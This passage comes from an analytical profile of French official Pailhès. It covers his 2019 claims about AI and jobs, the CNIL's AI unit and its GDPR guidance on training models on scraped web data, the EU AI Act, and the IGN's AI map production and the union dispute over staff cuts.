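The figures cannot establish this, because a job loss is a change over time and the slide gives only one year for jobs. If German industry had employed nine million people in 2014 and robots had eliminated a million of those jobs by 2019, the slide would look the same. The robot figures are also five years older than the job figures, so they leave out every robot installed in between.

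Causation may also run the other way. Germany has a larger population and a large car industry, and car factories buy many robots. It could have more robots because it has more industry, and two countries are too few to separate that explanation from the one on the slide. A better test would follow similar factories for several years, compare employment at those that bought robots and those that did not, and check whether the buyers had simply taken work from their competitors.

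His title made a cautious claim that may well be true, since "not always" needs only one genuine example. But even good evidence on factory robots would have little bearing on AI in offices. On another slide in the same set, he warned that AI would affect skilled work through "cognitive tasks", as well as some jobs based on personal contact. He treated the effect on employees mainly as a matter of training and working conditions.

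### The risks he named

Pailhès warned most directly that governments might become disappointed with AI, decide again that it did not work, and move on to something else. AI had already gone through two "winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, when the technology fell short of expectations and investors withdrew. He also warned about the loss of researchers, public mistrust over data, energy use, and dependence on foreign technology. On the last of these, he quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever masters AI will control the world.

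In the hearing and the two sets of slides, he did not mention people losing control of an AI system or using one to cause a catastrophe. The closest he came was listing the certification and robustness of AI systems among the topics for the Paris meeting. He discussed military AI as a capability that France needed, but not how it might be misused. No member of parliament asked him about such dangers, so his silence does not show that he dismissed them.

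## At the CNIL from 2019 to 2024, and at the IGN since

Pailhès returned to the CNIL in November 2019 as director of technology and innovation. Gwendal Le Grand, who previously held the post, had become the authority's deputy secretary-general that June, according to MLex's *French data watchdog names Le Grand deputy secretary-general* (2019).

The technology director can influence the CNIL's decisions but has no vote on them. The CNIL's eighteen commissioners adopt its opinions and recommendations. Its president decides whether to inspect an organisation and can order it to comply with the law. A separate committee of six commissioners, which does not include the president, imposes fines. The staff who prepare these cases work in another directorate, which handles investigations and sanctions. The technology director's engineers explain to all of them how a system works and what its owner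 could reasonably change.

The American company Clearview AI, for example, had copied billions of photographs of faces from public websites to build a search engine that it sold to police forces. In November 2021 the CNIL's president ordered it to stop collecting pictures of people in France and to delete those it held. Clearview did not reply, and in October 2022 the sanctions committee fined it 20 million euros. A case like this depends on technical questions that engineers can answer, such as whether the company turns each face into a numerical template that can identify a person. But Pailhès had no power to impose or block the fine.

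### The department and its AI unit

The CNIL describes the department's main task as making technical expertise available to the whole institution. By September 2024 it had around fifty staff in four units. One was the technology expertise department, where Pailhès had worked before 2013. The digital innovation laboratory (LINC) studies new uses of data and builds prototypes, and the digital department runs the CNIL's computer systems. The fourth unit, for artificial intelligence, started in 2023 with about five people.

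The CNIL announced the AI unit in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It said it was creating the unit to better understand the privacy risks of AI systems and to prepare for the European regulation on AI, which was still under negotiation. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in Italy. The CNIL also received complaints and opened an inquiry, but did not block ChatGPT.

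On 16 May 2023 the CNIL published a four-part action plan to study how AI systems work and affect people, guide developers towards systems that respect personal data, support French and European companies, and inspect systems already in use. This meant both helping developers and checking their work. Companies may hesitate to describe their difficulties to an authority that can fine them, and the authority may find it awkward to punish a project it advised on. The CNIL had this problem long before AI, and keeping advice and sanctions in separate directorates only partly solves it.

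The third strand included a "sandbox", in which CNIL staff advise a few chosen projects closely for several months. It does not suspend any rules, despite its name. The 2023 round was for AI in public services, and the CNIL selected four projects and offered help to four more. One of the selected projects was Albert, a language model that DINUM, where Pailhès had been AI coordinator, was developing to help public employees answer questions. The other three came from the national employment agency, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city authority of Nantes, which wanted to help households use less water.

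Eight projects are very few compared with all the AI systems in the French administration. The sandbox is more useful if the CNIL publishes advice based on what it learns, as its guidance was meant to do.

### Training a model on other people's web pages

The GDPR predates chatbots, and several of its principles seem to clash with the way developers build them. An organisation must collect data for a specific purpose, keep no more than it needs, and delete it after a time. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, and people may use the models for purposes the developers have not thought of.

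The CNIL consulted on draft guidance in October 2023 and published its first final recommendations on 8 April 2024. It concluded that the principles still apply but leave more room than many developers had feared. The developer of a general-purpose model need not list every future use, but must state what type of system it is building and what the system could foreseeably do. A very large training set can be lawful if the developer has selected and cleaned the data. A second set of drafts, published in June 2024, covered scraping, the copying of data from websites. The CNIL completed the scraping guidance in June 2025, after Pailhès had left.

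Suppose a start-up in Lille wants to train a French chatbot on 50 million public web pages. Many contain names, opinions, photographs or details of a divorce, and the GDPR protects this information even though anyone can read it. The start-up needs a legal basis for using it. It cannot realistically ask millions of strangers for consent, so it will probably rely on "legitimate interest", which has three conditions. Its aim must be lawful and clearly defined. It must need the personal data, so that using less would not give a similar result. The rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest, taking into account what they could reasonably expect.

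The last condition is the hardest to meet, and most of the CNIL's safeguards concern it. The start-up should decide in advance what it will collect, and leave out sites where most of the content is sensitive, such as health forums. It should also leave out sites that signal that they refuse scraping, for instance in the file that gives instructions to automated programs. If it still collects irrelevant personal data, it should delete them as soon as it notices. It should also publish which kinds of sites it used and give people a way to object.

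Suppose a woman finds that the chatbot repeats something she posted in 2011 about her debts. The start-up can easily delete her post from its training set, but removing it from the model is much harder, because training has spread the post's influence over millions of numerical settings. The CNIL prefers that the developer retrain the model, but if that would be disproportionate, it can accept a filter that stops the chatbot from producing the information.

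The obvious weakness is that the start-up makes the first judgement about its own interests, and the woman learns of it only if something goes wrong. Few people will read a notice on the website of a company they have never heard of. But requiring consent would make this kind of training practically impossible in France, while French people went on using models trained elsewhere. The CNIL's compromise is reasonable if the agency inspects developers often enough for them to take the conditions seriously. The approach fits the view Pailhès defended in 2019, that clear rules create trust, but the commissioners adopted the recommendations and nothing in them can be credited to him by name.

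His public statements from these years are harder to find than the CNIL's. The IAPP lists him as a speaker at two of its conferences, on privacy technology in 2022 and on "AI Beyond Privacy: Solving the Governance Dilemma" in 2023. The titles show which subjects he worked on but not what he argued.

### What the AI Act changed

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, in his last weeks at the CNIL. The GDPR applies to AI only when it involves personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate machines or toys, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so its supplier must test it, document it and make human supervision possible. The Act bans some uses, including building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, as Clearview did.

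Each country chooses the authorities that enforce most of the Act. In 2022 the Conseil d'État recommended giving the main role in France to a strengthened CNIL, but in September 2025 the government published a plan to divide the work among some fifteen bodies, coordinated by the consumer protection and fraud directorate. The CNIL would supervise several of the banned practices and many high-risk uses, including recruitment, biometrics and policing. The plan needed Parliament's approval. The European Commission supervises the largest general-purpose models itself, so the CNIL deals with companies such as OpenAI mainly through the GDPR.

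The bans have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. The powers that the new AI unit had begun preparing for therefore came slowly, and the CNIL would share them with other bodies.

Michel Combot succeeded Pailhès on 1 October 2024. Like Pailhès, he had studied at Télécom Paris and worked at ARCEP and in ministerial cabinets. But he came directly from Numeum, the trade association of French digital companies, and had earlier run the telecoms operators' federation for seven years. He knew the industry well and had been paid to defend its interests before the state. The technology director does not vote on sanctions, which limits the risk of bias, but his department's advice still affects what the commissioners consider feasible.

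### From regulator to mapmaker

By then Pailhès was already at the IGN. The institute publishes the minutes of each board meeting in a file named after the next one, so its *DELIBERATION DU CONSEIL D’ADMINISTRATION DU 29 NOVEMBRE 2024* (2024) contains the minutes of 20 September. They list him as attending for the directorate of operations and territories. Sébastien Soriano, the IGN's director general and a former president of ARCEP, told the board that he had just recruited Pailhès.

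Soriano planned to split that directorate, which had almost 900 staff. One half would collect data from aircraft, satellites and lasers, and the other, under Pailhès, would turn the data into maps. Soriano wanted to use AI to automate more work wherever this made sense, including work on the basic maps that the IGN must by law produce.

Staff representatives on the institute's staff committee voted unanimously against the change. In the board's advisory vote on 29 November, all six of them opposed it again and the other 17 votes were in favour, according to the minutes in IGN's *DELIBERATION DU CONSEIL D’ADMINISTRATION DU 14 MARS 2025* (2025). Soriano said that about fifteen people would have to change jobs, and admitted that the plan had aroused little enthusiasm. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, and Pailhès became director of data, maps, forest and territories.

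His role at the IGN is to manage production. According to IGN's *Décision n°2026-88-SG fixant l’organisation générale* (2026), his directorate sets up the production lines that combine data from several sources and keep the maps up to date. It includes the forest service, the map service, the service for vector and 3D data, quality control and five regional directorates. Another directorate drafts the institute's strategy and plans its work, and the information systems directorate handles software development. IGN's *DECISION N° 2026-439 portant délégation du directeur général* (2026), in circulation by July 2026, still names Pailhès as director and authorizes him and his two deputies to sign orders and contracts up to 250,000 euros.

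### How the IGN makes maps with AI

The most developed example is a detailed map of land cover, which the government uses to measure how much countryside is being covered by buildings and roads. Pailhès told Parliament in 2019 that this was one of the few uses of AI under way in environmental policy. People label features such as roofs, meadows and swimming pools on a sample of the IGN's aerial photographs, and a program learns from these examples to classify the rest. Photo-interpreters, who are trained to read aerial images, then correct the results where the program fell short. By June 2025 the IGN had finished two editions of the map for 98 of France's departments and was starting a third.

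The corrections matter because the government is interested in changes between editions, and these are small. In a commune of 1,000 hectares, builders might cover five hectares between two editions. A program that is right about 99% of the area would still get ten hectares wrong in each edition. If the errors fell in different places, comparing the two maps would show up to 20 hectares of false change, four times the real amount.

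A new forest map also uses AI to distinguish about thirty types of tree cover, and the first results in a test area were good. The agriculture ministry pays for a register of farm parcels, on which European subsidies depend. For this register, the IGN has built models that recognise crops, ploughing and mowing on satellite images. Clouds often hide the fields, so the IGN is combining the images with radar, which passes through clouds. Hedges have been hard to identify because a hedge and a row of separate trees look alike from above.

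The institute is also moving from one program per task to more general models. A July 2026 agenda from the national council for geographic information (CNIG, 2026) lists a presentation of Maestro, the IGN's "foundation model". Such a model first learns from large numbers of unlabelled images by filling in hidden parts, and then needs fewer human-labelled examples for each new map. The listed speaker is Charles-Pierre Astolfi, the head of information systems, not Pailhès.

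Thierry Touzet, a technician who represents the UNSA union on the board, objected to managers presenting all this as a revolution. He said the IGN had been classifying images by computer since the 1980s or 1990s and had made part of the previous forest map that way. He also pointed out that somebody has to define exactly what counts as built-over land before any program can detect it.

### The dispute over technicians

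In June 2025 the CGT, one of France's largest trade unions, told the IGN's board that management had announced a 30% cut in production staff over five years. The statement appears in IGN's *DELIBERATION DU CONSEIL D’ADMINISTRATION DU 28 NOVEMBRE 2025* (2025). In the discussion that followed, Soriano neither repeated nor disputed the figure, but he confirmed the method, speaking of not replacing retiring production technicians and of ending a number of temporary contracts. In November 2024 he had said that the IGN would replace only some of the technicians who retired, and would hire engineers.

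His argument is partly financial. The IGN's 2025 budget forecast a deficit of 16.9 million euros, nearly all of it on the basic maps, and only 14 days' worth of cash at the end of the year. A government inspector had found that inflation, a shrinking state subsidy and falling sales had together unbalanced its finances since 2022. Soriano argued that automation saves work without lowering quality, and that some users would accept less precise data if the IGN updated it more often.

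Sales are falling partly because the IGN now gives most of its data away. The board's previous president, Emmanuelle Prada-Bordenave, traced this policy to the "loi Lemaire", the Digital Republic Act that Pailhès had helped prepare as chief of staff. The CGT blamed European decisions about free public data. It accepted the aim, but complained that the state had never properly made up for the lost income.

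The union's main argument is that the institute is cutting jobs to close a budget gap and using AI to justify the cuts. Its representative Anne Samica warned that automatic production with little correction would lower the quality of the data until they no longer met users' needs. Éric Peyrouse, a representative of the CFDT, another large union, also said in March 2025 that AI was not enough to make up for the cuts, according to the minutes in IGN's *DELIBERATION DU CONSEIL D’ADMINISTRATION DU 27 JUIN 2025* (2025).

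At the same meeting Pascal Lory, from the ministry that commissions the land-cover map, said the IGN's investment in AI had delivered data faster and saved money for its clients. This is real support for Soriano because it comes from a customer. But the land-cover map was a new product that AI had made possible, so it does not show that the IGN can automate the older maps, which several hundred people maintain by hand, and keep their quality with fewer staff. Published error rates for the same map before and after automation would be better evidence, but neither side gave the board any.

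A contract that the board approved in June 2025 supports the unions on one point. Automation had not removed the need for human photo-interpreters, and some of the remaining work was going abroad while the IGN reduced the number of its own technicians. The contract lets the IGN pay outside companies to correct the land-cover map, for up to five million euros, and to label images for training its programs. When Touzet asked where the work would be done, the answer was India, Morocco, Tunisia, Romania and France. Touzet doubted that somebody in India could easily interpret the French landscape, and Samica feared that the institute would lose the skills it needed to check the contractors. Soriano replied that he was keeping photo-interpretation as an in-house skill, but that the IGN's staff could not do all of it. The board approved the contract by 15 votes to four, with two abstentions.

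Pailhès told companies in 2019 that automation does not always mean job losses, and he now runs the directorate where the IGN is testing that claim. But the staffing plan is not his. Soriano presented and defended it, and was already describing automation as a goal of the reorganisation when he announced that he had hired Pailhès. Pailhès joined the June 2025 meeting remotely to support the presentation of the outside contract, but his colleagues Philippe Gerbe and Timothée Royer answered the questions about it.
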